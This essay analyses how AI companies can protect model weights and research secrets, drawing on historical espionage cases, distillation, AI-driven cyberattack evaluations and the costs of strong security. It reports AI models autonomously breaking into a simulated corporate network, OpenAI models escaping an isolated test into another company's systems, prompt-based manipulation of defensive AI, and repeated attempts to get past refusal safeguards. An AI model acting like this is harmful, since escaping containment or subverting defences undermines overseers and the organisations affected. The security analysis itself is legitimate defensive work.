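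It isn't clear what a company could do with the proof. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Martindale also points out that buying conversations other people have already had with a model is harder to block than using fake accounts. Those customers may be genuine, so the provider would see nothing unusual.

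### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

A thief gains only what the weights offer beyond distillation. If, for illustration, distillation already gives a rival 60% of the benefit of a stolen model, stealing the weights adds the other 40%. In the Gordon-Loeb example with a $10 billion loss, the best spending on security was $607 million. If the loss is only $4 billion, the best spending falls to about $350 million, which is still substantial.

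Distillation probably captures a much smaller share of the most dangerous abilities. A company can refuse to answer questions about weapons and cyberattacks, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals. Stolen weights also make distillation itself easier, because whoever holds them can produce unlimited answers and see the full reasoning and internal probabilities, without a provider watching.

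The case for strong security is strongest before a model is released. Rivals can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can use, so to get its abilities they have to steal the weights or develop something similar. MiniMax reacted to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that distillers start almost as soon as the public gets access, and that each month a company delays release sets them back about a month. During the delay, the company can use the model in its own research.

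Keeping the strongest models unreleased is expensive, though, because customers who can't buy a company's best model may go to a competitor that sells its own. A company can reduce the loss by selling a smaller model to the public and offering the strongest only to customers it has checked, but this protects the model only if the checks work. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission got their key through firms that Anthropic had hired.

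## How well were earlier technological secrets kept?

Before AI, governments and firms tried to protect other secrets that rival states badly wanted, such as the designs of bombs, computers and stealth aircraft. In some cases historians now know what the rival obtained and how it was used. They even have the records of one country that stole such secrets, and nobody has comparable records for AI.

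### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had stricter security than any AI company has today. The army ran it and put its weapon design laboratory on an isolated mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Guards controlled the gates, censors read the mail, and some famous physicists travelled under false names. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers never knew what they were making. The main exception was Los Alamos, where scientists discussed the design fairly freely because they thought they couldn't finish it otherwise.

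Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 as part of the British delegation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). He gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb before it was tested. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, separately passed on information about the same weapon, so catching Fuchs alone would not have protected the secret.

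Fuchs spied for nine years. The Nuclear Museum dates the first clue to August 1949, when American codebreakers linked him to messages that Soviet agents in New York had sent in 1944. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the same month. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to the Bulletin, it is unclear how much the confession affected that order, but the case definitely influenced Truman's second directive on the weapon. The discovery of a theft, and not only the theft itself, can therefore speed up a race.

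Historians disagree about how much Fuchs mattered. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the project. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts that Soviet scientists were incensed when former intelligence officers made a similar claim in the 1990s. The scientists admitted that the stolen information had kept them off false trails, but said they still had to answer many questions themselves. One recent estimate is that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years.

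The Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one. On this estimate, the gap would have been 55 to 73 months without Fuchs, so he shortened it by between a ninth and a third. Without him, the Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, within the 1950 to 1953 range that American intelligence had forecast in 1946. Even with the design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium.

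The Center for AI Policy argues that if a single military project hidden in the desert couldn't keep its secrets, several private companies working in the open have little chance without big changes. This is a fair warning about algorithmic insights, which a researcher can take away in his head, as Fuchs did. AI researchers can also resign and join a competitor, which Los Alamos staff couldn't do. The time that spying saves a rival matters more in AI, too. Six months was a small part of the American lead in 1945, but it would be most of the seven months by which Chinese models have, on average, trailed American ones.

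### What East Germany gained by spying

The best measurement of the benefits of stolen technology comes from a database of material from informants in the West, which was kept by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, and survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the flow of this material with the productivity of West and East German industries from 1970 to 1989. They estimate that without espionage, East Germany's total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War.

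Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper had put the loss at only about 6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. They matched 189,725 items from 2,968 informants to 16 industries, using the Stasi's own keywords, and tested whether the gap with West Germany closed faster after an industry received more information. Because spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only the flow expected from informants already in place in 1970, and again using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the original. They also looked for an effect on West Germany's gap with 18 other countries, where there should have been none, and on average found none.

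Most of the stolen material was probably useless. Half the informants delivered four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington delivered 5,344. Of the items they assessed, Stasi staff graded only 2.8% as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. Items with low grades also seemed to help more than average ones, so the grades may not be very reliable. A defender who had protected the right few documents might have prevented much of the gain, but would have had to know which ones.

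Espionage didn't close East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany in electronics and computing, the sector where it tried hardest. About two-thirds of the stolen items that matched an industry concerned that sector. West German productivity there was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that the gap would have reached 6.6 times without the stolen information. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, says that East Germany did well at copying the IBM 360, a leading mainframe of the 1960s, but got stuck when it tried to make advanced memory chips. Its informants did deliver the technology for a one-megabit chip, along with a sample, in 1988.

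Spying also seems to have weakened East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents, while West German patenting didn't change. Macrakis considers the programme a failure partly for this reason. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because productivity rose overall, although Meyersson has also said it was "not a strategy to become a world leader". Patents are an imperfect measure of research because engineers working from somebody else's design have less to patent, and some of the decline may have been a sensible saving on research.

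The programme cost little compared with its benefit. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch gave its annual operating budget as 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German ones, or about 17.5 million West German marks at the unofficial exchange rate. The working paper values the extra output in 1988 at about 7.3 billion. The budget probably leaves out most salaries, but even ten times as much would have been under 3% of the benefit. In the simple contest between thief and company described earlier, a thief who has as much at stake as the defender, and no disadvantage, spends a quarter of the secret's value. East Germany spent far less, perhaps because it ran out of people to recruit before it ran out of money. If modern spy services face similar limits, attacks won't grow in proportion to the value of AI secrets.

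In other respects the comparison is less encouraging. East Germany gained most where it was already close to West Germany's level, presumably because its engineers could understand what they received. An extra item had about twelve times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps as in the quarter with the largest. China's leading AI companies are close behind their American rivals and should be able to use most of what they steal. They also face controls on advanced chips, and Glitz and Meyersson describe a similar restriction, the Western trade embargo, as a major reason for East Germany's spying.

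### Secret patents

From July 1940, US law let the patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret, with penalties that soon rose to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25, for inventions such as radar, codes and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of them at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to study how secrecy affects later invention.

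A patent application filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared the two groups, measuring each against ordinary patents of the same type and year. Later patents by inventors outside the government's wartime research programme were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years after the original, so secrecy seems to have delayed work that built on these ideas rather than prevented it.

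Firms that received many secrecy orders tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and some had not returned by 1960. The effect was strongest for small firms and those without a government research contract. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of terms from ordinary patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

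Gross tested whether the secrets held by tracing 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended, which suggests that the ideas had mostly stayed out of print until then. This is good evidence that the government can stop publication, but it doesn't show whether the government can stop spies, because a Soviet agent who copied a radar design would have left no trace in this data.

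The orders probably hurt their recipients more than voluntary secrecy would hurt an AI company. A wartime firm couldn't patent its invention or freely sell it, but an AI company can keep a training method secret and still sell the resulting model. The orders also delayed other people's inventions, and this effect applies more directly to AI, since researchers elsewhere can't build on a method they have never heard of.

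### When a blueprint isn't enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that people worry too much about stolen weapon designs. Copying beats inventing only if the copier can build the necessary industry fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads. Both conditions held a century ago. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and heavier than Britain's own. Germany matched the Dreadnought, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in about three years.

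Modern weapons are far more complex than earlier ones. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. With 300 components there are about 45,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and with 300,000 there are about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 on 5.6 million. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Much of the skill of making such things work together is tacit. Engineers learn it from experience and can't fully explain it. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that what can't be written down "can hardly be stolen", a line Gilli and Gilli quote in War on the Rocks.

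Their main example is China's struggle to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that China was struggling with jet engines as well as stealth. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, and China has since built it in large numbers. Complexity therefore gave the United States a long but temporary lead.

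The argument also holds better for some weapons than for others. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts it for systems that draw on many industries, but points out that the Dreadnought mostly recombined existing technology and that China has done better with precision-guided munitions than with fighters.

Model weights are close to the opposite of tacit knowledge, since a thief can run them without understanding how the company produced them. A training recipe is more like a fighter jet, because it includes many small decisions that only work together. But a lag of months suggests that rivals can reproduce AI methods much more easily than the F-22. People also take tacit knowledge with them when they change employers, as AI researchers often do. American industrial spies in Britain around 1800 looked for skilled workers as well as machines, according to a history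 that Glitz and Meyersson quote. Chipmaking is the part of AI that best fits the argument, because it needs extreme precision and years of factory experience.

### Warheads and root keys

The United States lost the design of its first plutonium bomb within about a year, but no one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon. Brundage offers the absence of thefts as evidence that security can work, even for something that has to be ready for use at short notice. Protecting the weapons took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. There were close calls, particularly when the Soviet Union collapsed and American and Russian officials had to cooperate to secure its weapons.

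His other example is the private keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. An authority uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign a website's certificate, and browsers trust signatures that trace back to the authority's "root" key. A thief with that root key could impersonate a bank or an email service. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet authorities routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them, because hardly anybody needs to see the keys. A sealed device does the signing, and the most important keys stay offline almost all the time.

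Keeping a key secret doesn't always prevent its misuse. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to sign hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. As far as anyone knows, the intruder never copied the keys. The contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission similarly gained access to the model but not its weights.

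Brundage wants companies to treat weights like the contents of a deep vault, with answers leaving only through well-understood channels. Weights are harder to steal than root keys in one respect, because the files are much larger. A root key takes up a few kilobytes at most, and Kimi K3's weights are hundreds of millions of times larger. But weights have to be loaded on many chips and used all day, while a root key may be needed only a few times a year. Checking an inventory can also reveal that a warhead has been stolen, but not that weights have been copied, because the original file is still there. And warhead security has mainly had to stop weaker thieves, because the strongest states mostly have warheads of their own.

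### Do secrets leak faster now?

American rules require agencies to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies. In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, the law professor Swire (2015) argued that many intelligence secrets no longer last nearly that long. He gave three reasons in a preview for Just Security. Computers and the internet make it easier to copy secrets, publish them and piece them together from small clues. Technical staff change jobs more often and are less sympathetic to secrecy. Intelligence agencies used to listen from outside the Soviet Union, but now they break into systems that ordinary people also use, where others can detect them.

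Swire asked people in the intelligence agencies about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked their files in 2013, and none of them called him a whistleblower. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company told Swire that over 90% of its employees would call Snowden one. AI companies recruit from the same workforce. But Snowden believed he was exposing surveillance of ordinary citizens, and an engineer has much less reason to publish a method for training models more cheaply.

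Swire didn't measure a half-life, and his examples may exaggerate the trend. The only secrets from 2010 that had come out by 2015 had lasted five years or less, so recent secrets would look short-lived even if nothing had changed. Fuchs also passed on the bomb design within months, long before the internet.

If Swire is right that the half-life of a secret has fallen from 25 years to two, the proportion of secrets still kept after *t* years would be 0.5^(*t*/2), which is 84% after six months and 71% after a year. A half-life that short would be a serious problem for a spy agency that needs to protect a source for decades, but would matter much less to an AI company whose methods will be out of date in a year.

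### Which secrets lasted, and did money help?

| Secret | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | About a year before spies passed it on; four years before a Soviet test |
| Dreadnought battleship | About three years before Germany had an equivalent |
| Secret wartime patents | Up to five years out of print for most; at least 55 years for two on codes |
| F-22 stealth fighter | About 12 years before China had its own stealth fighter in service |
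| Complete nuclear weapons | No known theft since 1945 |
| Certificate authorities' root keys | Routinely kept safe, though intruders have misused some signing systems |

The number of people who had to understand or handle a secret seems to have mattered more than the amount spent on protecting it. The Manhattan Project spent heavily on isolation and guards, but its designers had to share the details, and three of the people with access were spies. Stricter vetting would have cost less and might have done more, since British intelligence cleared Fuchs despite having received a report in the 1930s that he was a communist. The patent orders required little from the government beyond some reviewers' time, and they kept ideas out of print for years.

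Warheads are the best case for heavy security spending, but that money paid for guarding objects that few people ever need to touch. Nobody has compared similar secrets with different security budgets, so these cases can't show how much protection another billion dollars would buy. The cases support limiting access to model weights before spending heavily on guards.

Delays in using a stolen idea also protected its owner. The Soviet Union needed years to turn Fuchs's information into a bomb because it had to produce the plutonium. A rival AI company with enough chips could begin testing a stolen training method the same day.

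## Does AI make attack or defence cheaper?

Most of the budget in RAND's attacker classes pays for people. An OC4 operation, the standard effort of a leading state-sponsored group, has 100 people working for a year and $10 million, or $100,000 per person. If an AI model could do most of their work, a criminal gang with $1 million might manage an operation that used to require a state. But an AI company can also use AI to find its own weaknesses and watch its own networks, so cheaper labour could help either side.

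### How much of the work AI can do

The saving depends mostly on what the AI can't do. Let *h* be the share of the budget that pays for work an AI can take over, and *c* the cost of the AI as a fraction of the cost of the people it replaces. Then:

New cost = old cost × (1 − *h* + *hc*)

If AI costs 1% as much as people and can do 90% of the work, a $10 million operation would cost about $1.1 million. If AI can do only half the work, the operation would cost about $5.1 million, and even free AI would lower that only to $5 million.

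The Chinese state-supported campaign of September 2025, which used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, gives a rough idea of *h*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. It searched for flaws, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data, while people stepped in for a few decisions. The total saving was probably smaller than this suggests, because people also had to build the system that directed the AI and check its findings, some of which it had invented.

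AI cuts the cost of attacks through software but hardly changes the cost of stealing secrets by other routes. It can write a more convincing message to trick an employee, but a spy service still needs people to recruit an agent, hide a microphone in an office or tamper with a chip at the factory.

In the simple contest between thief and company, if attacks became ten times cheaper, *k*, the thief's cost of offsetting a dollar of defence, would fall from 4 to 0.4. With equal stakes, the chance of theft would rise from 20% to 71%. If each dollar of defence also became ten times as effective, the chance would return to 20%.

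### What AI attackers could do in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company, Zero Energy, which does sensitive commercial research, as an AI company does. Its network has separate sections for business, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models started on a machine with network access but no login details. They had to recover a scrambled form of the research section's administrator password, which would give them control of its Windows computers. AISI gave them this goal and no other guidance.

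AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the simulation every time, although AISI had not planted a way in. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | | |
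| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

$1 million would buy about 6,000 such attacks at $168 each. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). As recently as March, the best public model could get only a little more than halfway through a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt.

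The test was easier than a real theft in several respects. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one of Windows' protections for passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Zero Energy had nothing like the isolated enclaves that the draft SL5 standard requires for model weights.

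Even so, the result is a serious warning. Woodward and Rogoyski had concluded that AI mostly exploits familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software, and does not yet create access where basic security is sound. But Zero Energy followed many standard precautions, and experts had reviewed its design. Government systems may not be safe either. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a report that Anthropic's Mythos could breach the most sensitive classified American systems within hours, though it is unclear how much access the model had at the start.

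### How fast the attackers are improving

Researchers can track AI's progress in cyber tasks by recording how long human experts need for each task, then finding the longest tasks that a model can usually complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that the length of these tasks was doubling every few months, as did a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

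| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI doesn't yet know whether their results are part of a new, faster trend.

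These measurements probably understate what a rich attacker could do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computing produced a similar amount of extra progress through an attack, with no sign of levelling off. Working with the security firm Irregular, AISI also found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical tests. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million to get into Zero Energy.

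Other scores overstate progress. In July, Kimi K3 failed to use any of the 41 browser flaws in the ExploitBench benchmark to run its own code, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months, and 42% on a harder test, ExploitGym. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training. The 39% score is more useful for predicting attacks on new software, and it is still high enough to worry about.

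OpenAI now rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", its top category of cyber risk. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating. But in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found that the slightly older model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by a hardened system, which is a problem for any company trying to judge whether its own defences are good enough.

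### Breaking in and staying hidden

AI has improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking into systems. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March that AI attackers were noisy and fairly easy to spot.

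An egress limit can make copying model weights take nine days even after heavy compression, so an AI that broke in within 15 hours would still have to stay hidden for more than a week. The limit protects research ideas much less, because an intruder could copy a few pages and leave before anyone had read the first alert.

CSIS expects AI to help defenders watch networks continuously, sort alerts and shut out intruders sooner than people could. But the best results so far come from pilots and controlled tests, not from large networks in daily use. Attackers have also targeted defensive AI itself, using carefully worded text to make it reveal confidential information or act against its owner, and feeding it misleading data. AI agents with inside access are a new kind of insider risk. In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI models got out of a supposedly isolated test and into the systems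 of another company, Hugging Face.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

The price of finding a serious flaw has fallen very quickly. In *The falling cost of a hack*, the security company Xint describes testing seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in the Chrome browser, which was not in their training data. An earlier model had used 25 hours and $350 without finding it. By July a model could find it for $43, and by September for $4.24 in 13 minutes. (Xint sells a service that finds flaws, and results for a single flaw may not be typical.)

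Defenders can buy the same AI searches for software flaws as attackers, at the same price. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have programmes that use their models to repair widely used software.

AI can also patch software flaws. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and completed in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and each task cost about $152, but AI models have improved considerably since then.

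Getting a patch into use takes much longer than writing it. Ji and Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* that the hard part is making sure a patch works and installing it without breaking anything. A power company can't easily switch off its control system to test a patch. An AI company has more freedom to shut systems down, but it might not want to interrupt a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips.

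Ji and Lohn think that restricting access to a powerful model only buys time. In June 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, AISI found, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If defenders start work as soon as the best model appears and thieves have to wait for an open one, then:

Time exposed = time to find, test and install the fix − defenders' head start

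An organisation that finishes within three months is ahead of the thieves, but one that takes a year is exposed for five to eight months. The head start is shorter against a state with good models of its own, or somebody who gets around a closed model's safeguards.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, researchers using AI found two flaws that had existed for years in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Either one could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in, and together they received a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

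The researchers and PHP's maintainers had planned to announce the flaws and fixes together, but details leaked first, and the maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October. Website operators around the world took services offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes. AI could also make unpatched servers easier to attack.

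OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reported in an article also called *PHP2Shell*. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Both could be true, because attackers may then have learned of the flaws from the leak or found them independently. Either way, defenders had lost their head start before most of them knew about the flaws.

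Many operators then spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed properly. An up-to-date list of every program on their machines would have helped them much more than better AI for finding flaws, and such a list costs very little compared with a secure data centre.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had discovered, during tests of unreleased models, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have weaknesses. These are mathematical, so fixing programming mistakes won't remove them. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

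The remedy is to move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which uses different mathematics and which NIST has standardised to withstand future quantum computers. The companies now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, starting with critical systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA had called for a faster transition three days earlier, and that eight large technology companies had supported it. Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that week, though independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical.

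For AI secrets, the consequences depend on which cryptographic algorithms are weak. A spy could record encrypted weights as they travel between data centres and decrypt them later. But if the cost of matching a model falls by two-thirds each year, weights that a spy decrypts after two years are worth only about a ninth of what they cost to train. A weakness in digital signatures would be more urgent. The draft SL5 standard relies on signatures to decide which code may enter the enclaves, and chips use them to prove what software they are running. A thief who could forge signatures might get hostile code approved.

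Neither company can assume that it alone knows about the weaknesses it found. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, so a third might too. The deadline at the end of June is almost seven months after the announcement, and AISI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in June 2026, so open-weight models could find similar weaknesses before the deadline. The discoveries came from unreleased models, which may give defenders longer, but a rival state may have unreleased models as well.

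The attack methods are also valuable secrets, and are probably short enough to memorise. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the methods and tightened security around their most capable models. This is a clear case where a better model creates something new to steal and so needs more protection.

### Software that a computer has proved correct

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, which finding and fixing flaws one at a time cannot do. An engineer writes a mathematical description of what the program must do, such as never letting a message leave an enclave unless it matches a request. Somebody then writes a proof that the code obeys this description for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs the tester thought to try. A small, well-tested program checks each step of the proof.

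The main obstacle to proving mathematically that software meets its specification has been labour. In 2009, researchers in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The whole project took around 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300, so engineers have mostly used the technique for small, critical components.

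AI could greatly reduce this cost, because writing the proofs takes the same skills as mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Verification is also one of the few security jobs that a company could safely give to a model it doesn't fully trust, because the checker would reject a wrong proof.

A proof can show that a program matches a description of what it should do, but people still have to get that description right. A verified program would have implemented the weak cryptography correctly and still been insecure. Faulty hardware can break the assumptions behind a proof, and a bribed employee can get around it. The best places to start are therefore the few small components that anyone stealing weights would have to get past, such as the software that enforces an egress limit or checks signatures. RAND's proposed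 inference centres follow this approach.

### Who benefits first?

Most organisations will probably be worse off at first. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while a defender has to test and install every fix. CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before defensive systems are fully in place.

Safeguards on public models slow attackers down but don't stop them. OpenAI reports that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be lower because OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts. These safeguards don't restrain anyone who runs an open-weight model.

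A leading AI company is in a much better position than most defenders. It can use its strongest model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities months before anybody outside can use the model, with the safety filters off and full access to the company's source code. At recent prices, these searches cost almost nothing compared with training. The company can then delay wider use of the model until it has fixed the vulnerabilities the model found.

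This advantage is limited because the company relies on suppliers to patch much of the software it runs, and its own engineers keep adding new code. CSIS cites experts who have warned that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in more than 10% of cases. The advantage also lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. A thief who copies an unreleased model can use the company's best tool for finding flaws to attack whatever the company hasn't yet fixed.

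In the longer run, AI probably favours defenders of software that is small, stable and under their own control. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain once both sides have found most of the flaws, and AI should bring that point closer if companies remove flaws at least as fast as they add them. AI companies could reach that point for the systems that hold their model weights, because those systems can be simple. They are much less likely to reach it for the laptops, chat channels and meetings where researchers exchange ideas. As software becomes harder to break into, thieves will see better value in bribing employees.

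## How much does strong security slow AI development?

A company can protect its secrets and still lose a race if the protection slows its research too much. Brundage thinks this slowdown is a bigger burden for AI companies than paying for security staff and equipment. Companies don't publish figures for the slowdown, so any estimate has to start from how security takes up researchers' time.

### Where the time goes

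When a company divides knowledge into compartments, fewer people see each problem. Suppose a training run keeps failing, and each researcher has a 1% chance of recognising the cause. The chance that at least one recognises it is 87% among 200 researchers, but 39% in a compartment of 50. If one person in a hundred is compromised, the chance that the group contains a spy falls by the same amount. The American army accepted this trade-off for most of the Manhattan Project, but not at Los Alamos, where the bomb's designers talked fairly freely.

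OpenAI has limited what its staff can share with each other through a practice called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could work only on projects they were cleared for, and the team behind the o1 reasoning model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the company vetted staff more closely, and attributes the account to unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Still, OpenAI released its first reasoning models about four months before DeepSeek released R1, so tenting didn't stop it from leading. Without tenting, OpenAI might have finished sooner, but a rival might also have heard about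 the method earlier.

Waiting for approval slows short experiments most, proportionally. If testing and signing new code takes a day, a three-month training run takes about 1% longer, but a one-day experiment takes twice as long. The draft SL5 standard requires the full procedure only inside the Weight Enclaves, the isolated zones that hold the model weights. Elsewhere on the network, Thiergart and colleagues would let AI models run experiments with code that hasn't passed full human review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment with few privileges. Research that needs direct access to the weights, such as studying how a model works internally, would still have to wait. Any data from outside would also have to wait, because people have to review at least a sample of what automated screening flags.

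An isolated network also rules out tools that run on somebody else's computers. At ISL4, the level of protection for ideas that should stop most operations by leading intelligence services, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that don't run locally. That would be a serious loss for most software companies. Nevo cites statements by Google and Microsoft in 2025 that AI already wrote as much as 30% of their code. A frontier company can run its own model inside the network instead, but it may not be able to use its best model for everything. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the best model could stay within the limit on outgoing data by sending out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

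Rules about people and rooms add smaller delays. The secure areas have no video calls or wireless devices, so a colleague in another city can't easily join a discussion. Two authorised people have to be present at all times, so covering a job around the clock would take ten full-time employees instead of the usual five. ISL4 adds compulsory holidays and job rotations, which can expose what an employee has been hiding but also take experienced people away from their work. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

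### What a construction delay costs

Secure buildings take longer to plan, build and inspect than ordinary ones. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates what any delay in opening costs a data centre's owner, though it doesn't examine security. Its financial model covers a 100-megawatt American data centre that would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

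| Change | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|
| Opening 3 months late | $178 million |
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Opening 1 year late | $543 million |
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Electricity 25% more expensive | $110 million |
| Electricity twice as expensive | $441 million |

At about $1.5 million a day, a year's delay costs about $550 million, enough to pay for a 100-person security team for 11 years at the earlier estimate of $50 million a year. A company in a race could lose more, because a competitor that avoids the delay gets better models sooner and can use them to build the next generation.

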